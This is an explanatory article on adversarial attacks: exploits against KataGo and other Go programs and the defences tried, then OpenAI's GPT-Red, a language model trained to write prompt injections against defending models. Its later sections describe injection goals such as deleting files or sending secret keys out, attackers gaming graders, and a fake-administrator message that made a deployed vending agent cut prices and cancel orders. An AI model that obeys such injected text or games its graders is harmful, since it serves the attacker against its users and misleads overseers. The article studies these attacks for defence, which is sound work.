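Under the computer rules, that stone stays on the board. The large empty area touches both players' stones, so neither player gets points for it. If both players pass now, the attacker wins by 10 points to 8. KataGo could win easily by playing on and capturing the stone, but in positions like this it passed.

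This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, using 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's training. When KataGo searched with 8 visits, the attack still won 88% of games if the attacker modelled that search exactly, but it no longer worked at 32 visits. Timbers and colleagues' attack on a copy of AlphaZero had also ended with a badly timed pass.

Wang and colleagues say they had switched off the settings that make KataGo play as a person would, which some people suspected were the reason it passed. KataGo had also trained under these rules, among others, and received the rules in force as an input. After its final move, it predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, but it lost by 86.

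KataGo therefore made a real mistake under the rules it was playing by, but the objection is right that this is weak evidence about its skill at fighting for territory. Even a simple program that played random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves to make, the pass attack lost all 1,000 test games.

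### The cyclic attack

They then trained a second attacker against this patched version. It learned to capture large groups, which wins under human rules too. The next diagram leaves out the rest of the board:

```
. . . . . . . .
. . X X X X . .
. X O O O O X .
. X O X X O X .
. X O X a O X .
. X O O O O X .
. . X X X X . .
. . . . . . . .
```

KataGo's stones form a ring around three of the attacker's stones, and more of the attacker's stones surround the ring. The ring has one liberty left, the point marked *a*. If KataGo moves next, it can play there, capture the three stones inside and save the ring. If it plays elsewhere, the attacker plays at *a* and captures all twelve stones of the ring.

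Real games involved much larger rings, and the attack worked only on boards of at least 12 by 12. The attacker first placed a small group where KataGo would surround it, then slowly surrounded KataGo's stones in turn. In one game the researchers analyse, the attacker began this encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved its ring and won by a huge margin. KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of a game, often until one move before the capture.

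The attacker used 600 visits a move in all these matches:

| KataGo's visits per move | KataGo version | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

At ten million visits, a single move takes over an hour even on high-end consumer hardware. In the sample games on the project's website, FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker risked large losses to capture the ring. At this setting, it won sample games by about 90 to 170 points but lost two others by 127.5 and 282.5.

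Training the attacker took the equivalent of more than 2,200 days on a single graphics processor, just under 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6%, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

Searching more did help KataGo. In eight of ten positions where it had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move with 500,000. But the attacker had also learned to set deeper traps. In games the attacker won against KataGo at ten million visits, the deciding mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 at 1,600 visits. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

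### Amateurs, experts and other programs

One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the cyclic attacker twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. FAR AI's *Human games* records that he also beat the pass attacker twice, both times by more than 250 points. The cyclic attacker then played over 2,300 public games online and earned a beginner's ranking of about 17 kyu.

KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and novices beat the attacker. The spinning-top picture predicts few such non-transitive cycles at this level of play, but it is based on players that hadn't trained to beat a particular opponent.

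People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, learned it from the attacker's games. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits a move.

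The trained attacker did less well against programs it hadn't practised against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It was at a disadvantage because its search was still predicting KataGo's moves. These rates are low, but remarkable for a player that novices can beat. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post about the attack, the researchers point out that a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's best player would rank among the top 250.

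The post's title is disputed. Its author argues that a program people can consistently beat isn't superhuman. A commenter objected that people had needed another program, trained at great expense, to find the method. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and their wins still count as their own. The disagreement is partly about whether to judge KataGo by its results against players who don't know the attack, which are far beyond any human's, or by its worst result, which shows a glaring weakness.

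### Did self-play simply never visit these positions?

Using only legal moves, both the attacker and human players repeatedly produced positions that look nothing like normal Go. The rarity of these positions in normal play therefore did not protect a program against an opponent who wanted to create them. This counts against another objection, that a program could be excused for playing such unusual games badly.

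KataGo may never have corrected the mistake because it so rarely met these positions. David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimates in the same discussion that large rings in real danger occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. He had begun starting a small share of KataGo's training games from positions that contained them, and within two months its judgement of many such positions had changed dramatically. The network could evidently learn about rings, at least in part, once it saw enough of them.

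As with the robots, an attacker had to exploit a specific weakness in KataGo, and unusual positions alone were not enough. Wang and colleagues wrote simple programs that played random moves, filled the edges, spiralled inward or mirrored KataGo's moves. Their games were also unlike ordinary self-play, but these programs almost never beat the patched KataGo.

Wu suggests this weakness lies in how the network counts liberties. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between nearby points. The network might count a group's liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone. If a stone has one liberty of its own and receives a total of three from the east, it passes four to the west. This works for a group shaped like a branching tree, but in a ring the total can travel all the way round and the same liberties can be counted again, so a group that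 is about to die looks safe.

Experiments support part of this explanation. Changing the colour of a single stone to break a ring could transform KataGo's evaluation, even when this barely affected the state of the game. Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity before and after such changes, and found clear differences in a few parts of one layer. They found no clear differences there when the ring was already broken and they moved an irrelevant stone. These tests show that KataGo reacts to the ring itself, but not that it counts liberties twice. Wu put his confidence in the general explanation at a little over 70%.

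It is harder to tell how much of the fault lies with the training games and how much with the type of network. Wu found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo also badly misjudged rings, but all of them combined convolutional networks with similar self-play training. The most likely explanation is that both contributed, because the network learned a shortcut that suited its design and self-play almost never produced a game in which the shortcut failed.

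### Taking away an agent's moves

Self-play also leaves out some situations caused by the environment rather than by opponents. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, trained an attacker that removes some of an agent's legal moves before the agent chooses. In practice, a broken motor or a discontinued software service could have a similar effect. The attacker controls the environment instead of playing the game, so it can cause losses that no amount of skill would prevent.

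A random removal often deletes a move the agent didn't need. The learned attacker instead looks for decisions that come up often and where losing the best move is costly. If the agent reaches decision $h$ with probability $\rho(h)$, forcing it to make move $a_f$ instead of its best move $a^*$ costs it roughly

$$\rho(h)\,\bigl[Q(h,a^*)-Q(h,a_f)\bigr],$$

where $Q$ is the result the agent can expect after each move.

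In the largest of several poker games, with 5,531 different decision situations for the victim, the victim lost an average of 0.09 points a hand when it had all its moves. It lost 0.63 when moves were removed at random and 3.00 when a learned attacker chose which to remove. The difference could come partly from the attacker removing moves in more situations, so Kujur matched the number of situations in a smaller poker game. The attacker still did more than twice as much damage as random removal.

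Which move the attacker removed also mattered in a chase on a small grid. Always removing "up" barely affected the agent being chased, because it found another route. When the attacker chose which move to remove at each position, the agent's average score fell from 0.70 to −0.58.

In one of the medium-sized poker games, Kujur let an agent keep training after the attacker had settled on which moves to remove, but the agent's results didn't recover. Unlike a Go agent, which can learn to recognise a ring with more practice, an agent with a missing move can't regain it through training.

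## Go after the attack: three defences and their results

Training can't give an agent a move it lacks, but it might remove KataGo's weakness, because a Go program can practise recognising when a ring of stones is in danger. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and trained new attackers against each.

Go programs should be easy to defend against attacks. They play far better than people, and an attacker can only make legal moves. Because Go is a zero-sum game, resisting attacks doesn't conflict with playing well, at least in principle. The cyclic attack was also an obvious first target, since a novice can quickly learn to defend against it.

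### Three meanings of robustness

Tseng and colleagues call a program human-robust if nobody can make it lose through a blunder that a person would have avoided. To make this precise, they imagine an observer who knows everything about the game and can hand some of the program's decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a much better result. The definition requires intention because some beginners protect themselves by accident, wasting moves to capture already doomed stones that an attack could use later.

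The second definition concerns the cost of building an attacker. If $C(\pi')$ is the computing needed to train an attacker $\pi'$, the training-compute robustness of a program $\pi$ at level $p$ is

$$T_p(\pi)=\min_{\pi'}\{\,C(\pi') : \Pr[\pi'\text{ beats }\pi]\ge 1-p\,\},$$

where the attacker may use no more computing per move than $\pi$ does. Nobody can find this minimum exactly, but every successful attacker puts an upper limit on it. At $p=0.5$ it can't exceed the cost of training $\pi$ itself, since a copy of $\pi$ would win half the games.

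The third definition, inference-compute robustness, is how quickly a program's results against an attacker improve as it searches more positions. For comparison, the researchers measured how quickly the program's results improve against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed.

### KataGo's practice with rings

KataGo's creator, David Wu, had already begun the first defence in December 2022, when KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions that contained rings. As online players found other versions of the attack, Wu added positions for those too, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 KataGo was beating the original attacker in 94% of games without search, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website.

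The researchers then gave the attackers more training as well. The last column counts all of an attacker's training, including that of any earlier attacker it started from:

| KataGo version | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
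| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, with a bigger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic, with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

Wu added positions from both December attackers to KataGo's training in February 2024. The next attacker built a larger, oblong ring, and KataGo misjudged that one too.

The practice helped, since the original attacker had won 97% of its games against the undefended program at 4,096 visits. But protection didn't steadily increase with more practice. At 65,536 visits, the attacker trained against the May 2024 version won twice as often as the December attacker did against its own target. The later version may have been no safer, or the December attacker may have missed a better attack.

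Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten KataGo with the original attack, also learned the new ones. *Positional adversarial training*, another page from the project, describes his games against the December 2023 version. Using the cyclic attack developed against that version, he failed more than 20 times before winning at 512 visits. He found the bigger ring much easier, winning at 4,096 visits after only two failures.

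### The gift attack

The gift attack depends on two rules of Go rather than on rings. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent can't fill both at once. Under the superko rule used here, no move may recreate an earlier position of the whole board.

The diagram below is a simplified example, with the edges of the board on the left and at the bottom. The attacker plays X and KataGo plays O:

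```
O O O . .
X X O . .
. X O . .
X X O O .
a O b O .
```

The attacker's group has only one eye, on the left edge, so it should die. KataGo can play at *b* to connect its lone stone on the bottom row, or leave the corner alone until the attacker moves there. Instead, it gives away two stones:

1. KataGo plays at *a*. Its two stones in the corner now have only one liberty, *b*.
2. The attacker plays at *b* and captures both.
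3. KataGo would normally play where its lone stone used to be and capture the stone at *b*. But that would restore the position in the diagram, so the superko rule forbids it.
4. KataGo has to play somewhere else. The attacker fills the point KataGo needed, *a* becomes a second eye, and the group is safe.

KataGo could still escape by making a threat elsewhere that the attacker has to answer. The board would then be different, and the recapture would be legal. So when Pelrine carried out this attack, he played very solidly to leave KataGo few threats.

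In one sample game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24 and first made a harmless gift at move 206. A gift at move 344 revived a whole group, another at move 366 decided the game, and KataGo lost by 10.5 points.

KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives a list of the moves they forbid. In the discussion under *Beyond the Board*, a post about the three defences, Wu explains that the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. Similar shapes turn up in ordinary games, but the stones were usually played in a different order and the gift is harmless. If KataGo's stone at *a* in the diagram had come first, recapturing would produce a position that had never occurred. The network had apparently learned that the shape was safe, but not the exception.

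The mistake takes only two or three moves to play out, so search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring. Pelrine won with the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. But 512 visits weren't enough against the trained attacker, even though the researchers estimate that this version of KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

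### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's main training run devoted few games to the attack, and people had to supply the positions. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues automated the process and used far more of these games. Starting from the undefended 2022 program, they alternated between two steps:

1. Train the program until its results against the latest attacker stop improving. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that attacker and the rest against itself.
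2. Freeze the program and train the attacker until it wins most games again or reaches a limit on computing.

After nine rounds, the program could beat all the earlier attackers when it used at least 16 visits. Its training data still included games from every round, which served as an archive of past opponents. Forgetting was therefore not the problem here, although it had been a problem in many earlier contests between co-evolving populations.

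New attacks still succeeded. The researchers trained the ninth attacker for longer than the others, and they also trained two attackers that had taken no part in the earlier rounds:

| Attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | under 5% |
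| Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% | under 5% |
| Stalling attacker | 512 | 91% | 9% |
| Stalling attacker | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

All nine attackers captured rings, which differed in size, position and especially the shape of the attacker's stones inside. To a person, these differences were subtle, and no attacker was much harder to defend against than the others. Against the ninth, for example, capturing the stones inside before losing the ring was enough. The program had learned nine versions of the attack but not the general rule.

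The fresh attacker is the best test of this, because it started from a copy of the original attacker saved before the original had discovered the cyclic attack. The fresh attacker found its own version of that attack. In a game on the project's page *Iterated adversarial training*, it first let the defending program link its stones loosely, with gaps between them, and then threatened to cut the links. Each gap the defending program closed removed one of the ring's liberties, until one last connection made the whole ring capturable. A person could have avoided this by playing almost anywhere else, for example by making one of the many available captures.

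More search protected the program against the fresh attacker, whose win rate fell from 81% to 4% with eight times as many visits, but it helped much less against the ninth attacker. By the researchers' third definition, the program was therefore fairly robust to the fresh attacker but not to the ninth, though a person could have avoided the losing mistakes against both.

The rounds also show that a failed attack can make a program look safer than it is. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did poorly against the programs they had trained to beat, but the ninth attacker later beat all of those programs, even when they searched heavily.

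This practice appears to have made the program weaker at ordinary Go. The undefended version it started from won 66% of their games when each used 4,096 visits. The results form a non-transitive cycle in which the original attacker beats the undefended KataGo, the undefended version beats the defended one, and the defended version beats the original attacker.

### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

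For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues tested Wu's suggestion that the convolutional network caused the weakness. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can directly combine information from any parts of the board, not just neighbouring ones. The program learned only from its own games, so it couldn't have copied the weakness from a convolutional program.

The new program needed much more search than KataGo to play well, but at 32,768 visits it was about as strong as the best professionals. At 65,536 visits it won two of three games against professionals. According to the project's page *Vision transformer*, it lost the other after misplaying a complicated corner opening that had troubled earlier Go programs, and it won the rematch after its opponent agreed to avoid that opening.

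A retrained cyclic attacker won 78% of its games against the transformer at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat it at that setting. The original attacker, which had never played against a transformer before, still won 2.5% of games when the transformer used 512 visits.

This result shows that a program can have this weakness without a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, or deep learning more generally, but they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would withstand the attack. The transformer had only 563 days of training on a single graphics processor, and the attacker's training took more than four times as long, counting the training of the original attacker it started from.

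The type of network can still affect how often the attack works. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues compared a convolutional network with one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers, both trained on the same million human games. Each network then played the original cyclic attacker 720 times, starting from 24 positions that already contained rings. The convolutional network lost to the attack 70% of the time, and the mixed network 24%.

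They didn't train a new attacker against the mixed network, so its lower figure is weak evidence of how well it would resist one. KataGo's own defences had also looked good against the original attacker. The convolutional network's losses are perhaps more informative. It had learned from human games and never from self-play, so self-play can't be the only way to acquire the weakness. One likely common factor is that rings in danger are rare in both kinds of game, although the nine rounds show that adding many examples doesn't automatically teach a network to handle them in general.

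### The cost of attacking and defending

Attacks on KataGo took little computing compared with training KataGo from scratch, but a lot compared with teaching it to resist an attack that researchers had already found. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. Stopping a fixed attack therefore takes relatively little computing, but the next attacker can use a different attack and only has to find one that works.

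Tseng and colleagues first propose finding attacks more efficiently, so that a program can be trained against many more of them. One possibility is to disturb the network's internal activity directly during training, without first finding a game that would produce the disturbance. The approach might work if there are few enough kinds of attack to cover, or if a program eventually generalises from the ones it has seen. Nine rounds weren't enough to achieve either, and nobody knows whether many more would be.

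They also propose methods that train against a population of strategies, such as policy-space response oracles, or that aim directly for a Nash equilibrium, as DeepMind's DeepNash did in the board game Stratego. They tested neither in Go. The nine rounds already resembled policy-space response oracles in that each added a new response to the current program. A full version would choose more carefully which past strategies to practise against, but it would still have to find the attacks, which was the step that took the most resources.

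Training against a population made attacks harder in Czempin and Gleave's laser-tag game, and league training did the same in later experiments, but new attackers still won eventually. Both methods might work better in Go, though these results suggest they would make a program harder to attack but still beatable.

The last proposal is to let the program keep learning while attackers practise against it, so they have no fixed target. This could work for a program that people can reach only through its owner's servers. It would do less for KataGo, because anyone can download a copy, freeze it and attack it.

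### Go programs in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has become considerably stronger since these experiments. Volunteers still contribute games to its public training run. In April 2026, KataGo's training site announced a very strong new network, which the run then began using for self-play. The site's ratings come from about two million games, all between KataGo networks, so they don't measure how a network would do against a trained attacker.

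KataGo also adopted transformers in the summer of 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the game-analysis service AI Sensei, reports much stronger analysis at about the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights. The improvement might extend to rings, but the transformer in the third defence lost 78% of its games, which is a good reason not to assume so. The new networks may still do better than that transformer, which had no special training on rings.

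Nobody appears to have published a test of a newly trained attacker against any KataGo network from 2025 or 2026. The latest version with such a test is from May 2024, and it lost most of its games. In Go Magic's interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says Go programs still struggle with circular groups, among other things.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo in a different way in July 2026, winning a three-game match 2–1 with a two-stone handicap worth about 17 points. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), he needed the handicap because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. Shin also had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't calculate during his turns.

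Shin lost the first game badly. In the second, he chose a long corner opening that filled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up, as 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes. He won that game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, as 권 (2026) reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*.

Shin won with ordinary good play, protecting a lead he had from the start, so the match is evidence about KataGo's general strength, not its exploitability. Shin, the strongest player in the world, needed two extra stones to beat KataGo. Pelrine, an amateur, had used the cyclic attack to beat an earlier version after giving it nine extra stones.

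## GPT-Red: a language-model attacker trained together with its targets

In the Go experiments, researchers could teach KataGo to resist an attack only after someone had found it. Developers of language models have the same difficulty with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user. For example, a web page might contain instructions that lead an AI assistant to send its user's private files to a stranger.

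Developers often train a model on a collection of known attacks and reward it for resisting them. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPT-Red* that a model can learn the patterns in such a collection and still fail against an attacker that adapts. Their system, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a language model that learns to write prompt injections while a population of other models learns to resist them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an earlier project that also used reinforcement learning to find attacks, in that case on a browser agent.

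### One round of training

GPT-Red can change only one part of what the defender reads, such as a search result, the body of an email or a few unprotected files. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it will alter. It can try a limited number of attacks on the defender before it submits a final version. In a separate test with a frozen attacker, refining one attack over several tries worked better than making the same number of independent tries.

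A round of training has seven steps:

1. Choose a task, with its conversation and files, and choose which defender will face the attack.
2. Choose where the attack will go and what it should achieve, such as deleting files or sending a secret key to an outside server.
3. Let GPT-Red test attacks on the defender and submit one. Discard the test runs.
4. Check that the attack is valid. If it isn't, GPT-Red earns nothing.
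5. Insert the attack and let the defender carry on with its task from that point.
6. Calculate both rewards. GPT-Red earns reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns reward if it resists the attack and completes the original task.
7. Update both models by reinforcement learning.

The attacker's and defender's rewards usually aren't exact opposites, because the defender also has to finish its task. If it resists the attack but fails at the task, neither side has succeeded. For example, an assistant that never opened an email would be safe from malicious ones but useless for handling email.

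The check in step 4 prevents reward hacking, earning reward in a way the designers didn't intend. Ordinary programs and language models together reject attacks that break the rules, for example by exceeding a length limit or using the wrong format. The rules keep GPT-Red to what a real attacker could do. Someone who controls a web page can change its text but not how the defender's search tool works. If GPT-Red could alter the tool, it might win often without finding any weakness that a real attacker could use, and the defender would learn nothing useful.

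OpenAI also trained GPT-Red on jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get harmful help that the model should refuse. The checks for jailbreaks reject requests that already contain the forbidden material and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the defender's answer would give the user nothing new but a grader might still score it as harmful.

Attackers still often exploited ambiguous rules to make an automatic grader count a reasonable answer as a violation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company improved the grading for later tests to remove ambiguity and make it harder to exploit.

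### Frozen attackers, frozen defenders and a single defender

Wallace and colleagues ran a smaller-scale comparison of three ways to train a defender, using tasks in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. They trained one defender against a frozen model prompted to write attacks, another against a frozen model that could also test its attacks, and a third against an attacker that kept learning. The third defender improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

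During joint training, the attack success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist an approach, and rose again when the attacker found another. The attacker began with simple attempts to override instructions and later used more elaborate deceptions. The success rate would also rise and fall if both sides were just cycling through the same strategies, so the researchers tested saved versions of the attacker against earlier and later versions of the defender. Later attackers did better against nearly every version, which suggests that the attacker was gaining skills without forgetting old ones.

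Training only the attacker gave worse results. These attackers did well mainly against the defender they had trained with and were more likely to keep repeating one kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues mention this finding without giving figures.

In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often fell back on a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was learning too. One likely reason is that an attacker gains little by looking for new methods when it already has one that works. With many defenders, each resistant to different kinds of attack, the attacker gets more reward by probing each one for its particular weakness.

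To test whether an attacker would tailor its attacks to particular defenders, the researchers trained one against nine frozen defenders and replayed each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, so the attacker had evidently tailored them. The variety in this setup came from different kinds of target, unlike in AlphaStar's league, where it came mainly from different kinds of attacker.

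### Smaller studies of joint training

Researchers had trained language-model attackers and defenders together before GPT-Red. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys eleven such projects, most of them concerned with jailbreaks. In Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues, 2025), one model plays both attacker and defender and keeps learning in both roles. In MAGIC (2026), the attacker can converse over several turns to find weaknesses that no single message would expose.

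Several projects address the same training problems as GPT-Red in other ways. Yun and colleagues (2025) made attacks stop working once the attacker had found them, which pushed it to look for new kinds. Another method replays the defender's past failures so that the defender doesn't forget the hard cases. A 2024 project reversed GPT-Red's arrangement and trained one defender against a varied population of attackers. Wallace and colleagues consider their main advance over such work to be scale, in both computing and the range of tasks.

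A different difficulty arises if the attacker is too strong at the start. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026) deals with it in a method called GASP, which concerns misleading reasoning, not prompt injection. GASP starts with a model's correct solution to a problem it solves reliably. The model, acting as a "polluter", rewrites a short passage of the solution to introduce a mistake. The same model, now acting as the solver, has to continue from the altered passage and still reach the right answer. The polluter earns reward when the solver fails.

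GASP's reinforcement-learning method compares several attempts at the same problem. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\sigma_R+\epsilon},$$

where $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and the others' are about −0.4, so the model learns to do more of what worked. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The polluter stops learning too if all its alterations succeed. This is the disengagement that Cartlidge and Bullock found in their evolving populations.

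At first, the solver almost never recovered from an altered passage. Li and colleagues therefore showed the solver the correct and altered passages side by side, had it write a repair, and trained it to produce that repair when it saw only the altered passage. Repairs by GPT-5, a stronger model, were less useful because they were so unlike the smaller model's own writing that learning them required larger changes to the model. After training, four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters were better at finding and correcting mistakes, and often more accurate on unaltered problems.

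### The full-scale attacker

For the full version, OpenAI started GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it against a collection of earlier models and GPT-5.5 itself. This used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues describe it as the largest published run of safety training by reinforcement learning, but they don't give an absolute figure. By comparison, the attackers that beat the hardened versions of KataGo were trained with about 5% to 26% of the compute used to train their targets.

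OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human attackers on scenarios from a late-2025 competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. Gray Swan reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted only if the AI agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. OpenAI reports in its announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), that in its reconstruction, with GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios and people did so in 13%.

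Some of this advantage came from being able to test attacks on the target. Ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it couldn't test its attacks, and much better when it could. GPT-Red did better still, so its training also helped. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still think of scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate.

In a second test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a coding agent leak data in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. They progressed at a similar rate on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

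The most realistic test involved Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy, which the company Andon Labs built, talks to customers on the messaging service Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of Vendy and a simulation to practise on, along with three goals:

- Cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, the lowest price allowed.
- Order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50.
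- Cancel another customer's order.

It achieved all three on the real machine, using a message that appeared to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses and was testing new safeguards by July 2026.

This test shows that an attack developed in a simulation can work on a deployed agent. However, the simulation closely resembled the real system and let GPT-Red observe what the agent did with its tools. An outside attacker might have to learn this on the live machine, where repeated failures could attract attention. Wallace and colleagues describe only one agent and give no success rate over repeated attempts.

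### The effect on GPT-5.6

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to write attacks to train GPT-5.6, so GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders that learned alongside it. In the small-scale comparison, training against an attacker that no longer learned was the less effective method, but those frozen attackers had no special training, while GPT-Red had already learned from many opponents.

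To test whether GPT-5.6 had learned more than the particular attacks it practised on, the researchers measured how often each attack worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back from training one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding, where a model uses a wide range of tools to work on software. GPT-5.6's defence rates on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. It did generalise, though at the lower end nearly half the attacks still worked. Some of the failures may come from grading errors.

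When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the scenarios from the 2025 competition, less than 4% of its attempts succeeded. None of the attacks people had written for that competition worked against GPT-5.6, though the grader wrongly marked one as a success.

GPT-5.6 improved most against direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the developer's instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks. One kind of attack imitates the model's reasoning so that the model treats the attacker's text as its own. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI found no loss of ordinary ability and no sign that the model had become safer merely by refusing more legitimate requests.

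The gains didn't clearly extend to jailbreaks. In OpenAI's test with attackers that adapt over a conversation, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, though OpenAI considered these results preliminary. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and long conversations, so its attacks may have given GPT-5.6 little relevant practice.

### New attackers and outside tests

In Go, the most revealing test of a defence was to train a new attacker against the frozen program. Wallace and colleagues tested the finished GPT-5.6 with GPT-Red, which could adjust its attacks to GPT-5.6's responses but had finished learning before GPT-5.6 practised against it. They don't report training a new attacker against the finished model. The low success rates therefore measure how well GPT-5.6 resists an attacker whose methods it had practised against. A new attacker might find other methods that work, as one did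 in Go.

Outsiders can't download GPT-5.6 and practise on a private copy, as anyone can with KataGo, and few could afford training on GPT-Red's scale. They can still try attacks that other people have collected. Anthropic, a rival company, published a comparison using such attacks when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. It used a benchmark based on Gray Swan's competitions, with 1,130 attacks according to TechFeed.

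Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.8% against GPT-5.5 and 2.0% against Opus 5. GPT-5.5 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red's forerunners, so comparing the two GPT models measures only what practice against the latest version added, which was apparently almost nothing in this test.

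The three GPT-5.6 models also ranked differently in the two companies' tests. Terra and Luna are cheaper versions of Sol, and OpenAI's figures for all three appear in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026):

| Model | Share of GPT-Red's attempts that succeeded | Chance of a success within 15 attempts in Anthropic's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
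| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

The columns measure different things, and the differences in OpenAI's test are small. But Luna did best against GPT-Red and by far the worst against the outside attacks, so a good result against GPT-Red is a poor predictor of how a model will do against other attackers.

OpenAI continued this kind of training with GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from the company's own test of indirect attacks, which arrive through web pages, emails and other outside content. The defence rate rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so Astra failed about one-eighteenth as often. Gray Swan also tested both models on 1,810 attacks from its 2026 competitions. The chance of an attack succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for a version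 of Astra with safeguards switched on.

Astra's improvement therefore carried over to attacks from outside OpenAI, though to a lesser extent. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from practice against an attacker, since Astra is also a newer and more capable model. Two cheaper models from the same generation did worse in OpenAI's test. 鲍 gives defence rates of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. If both models faced the same test, GPT-6 Luna did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Luna.

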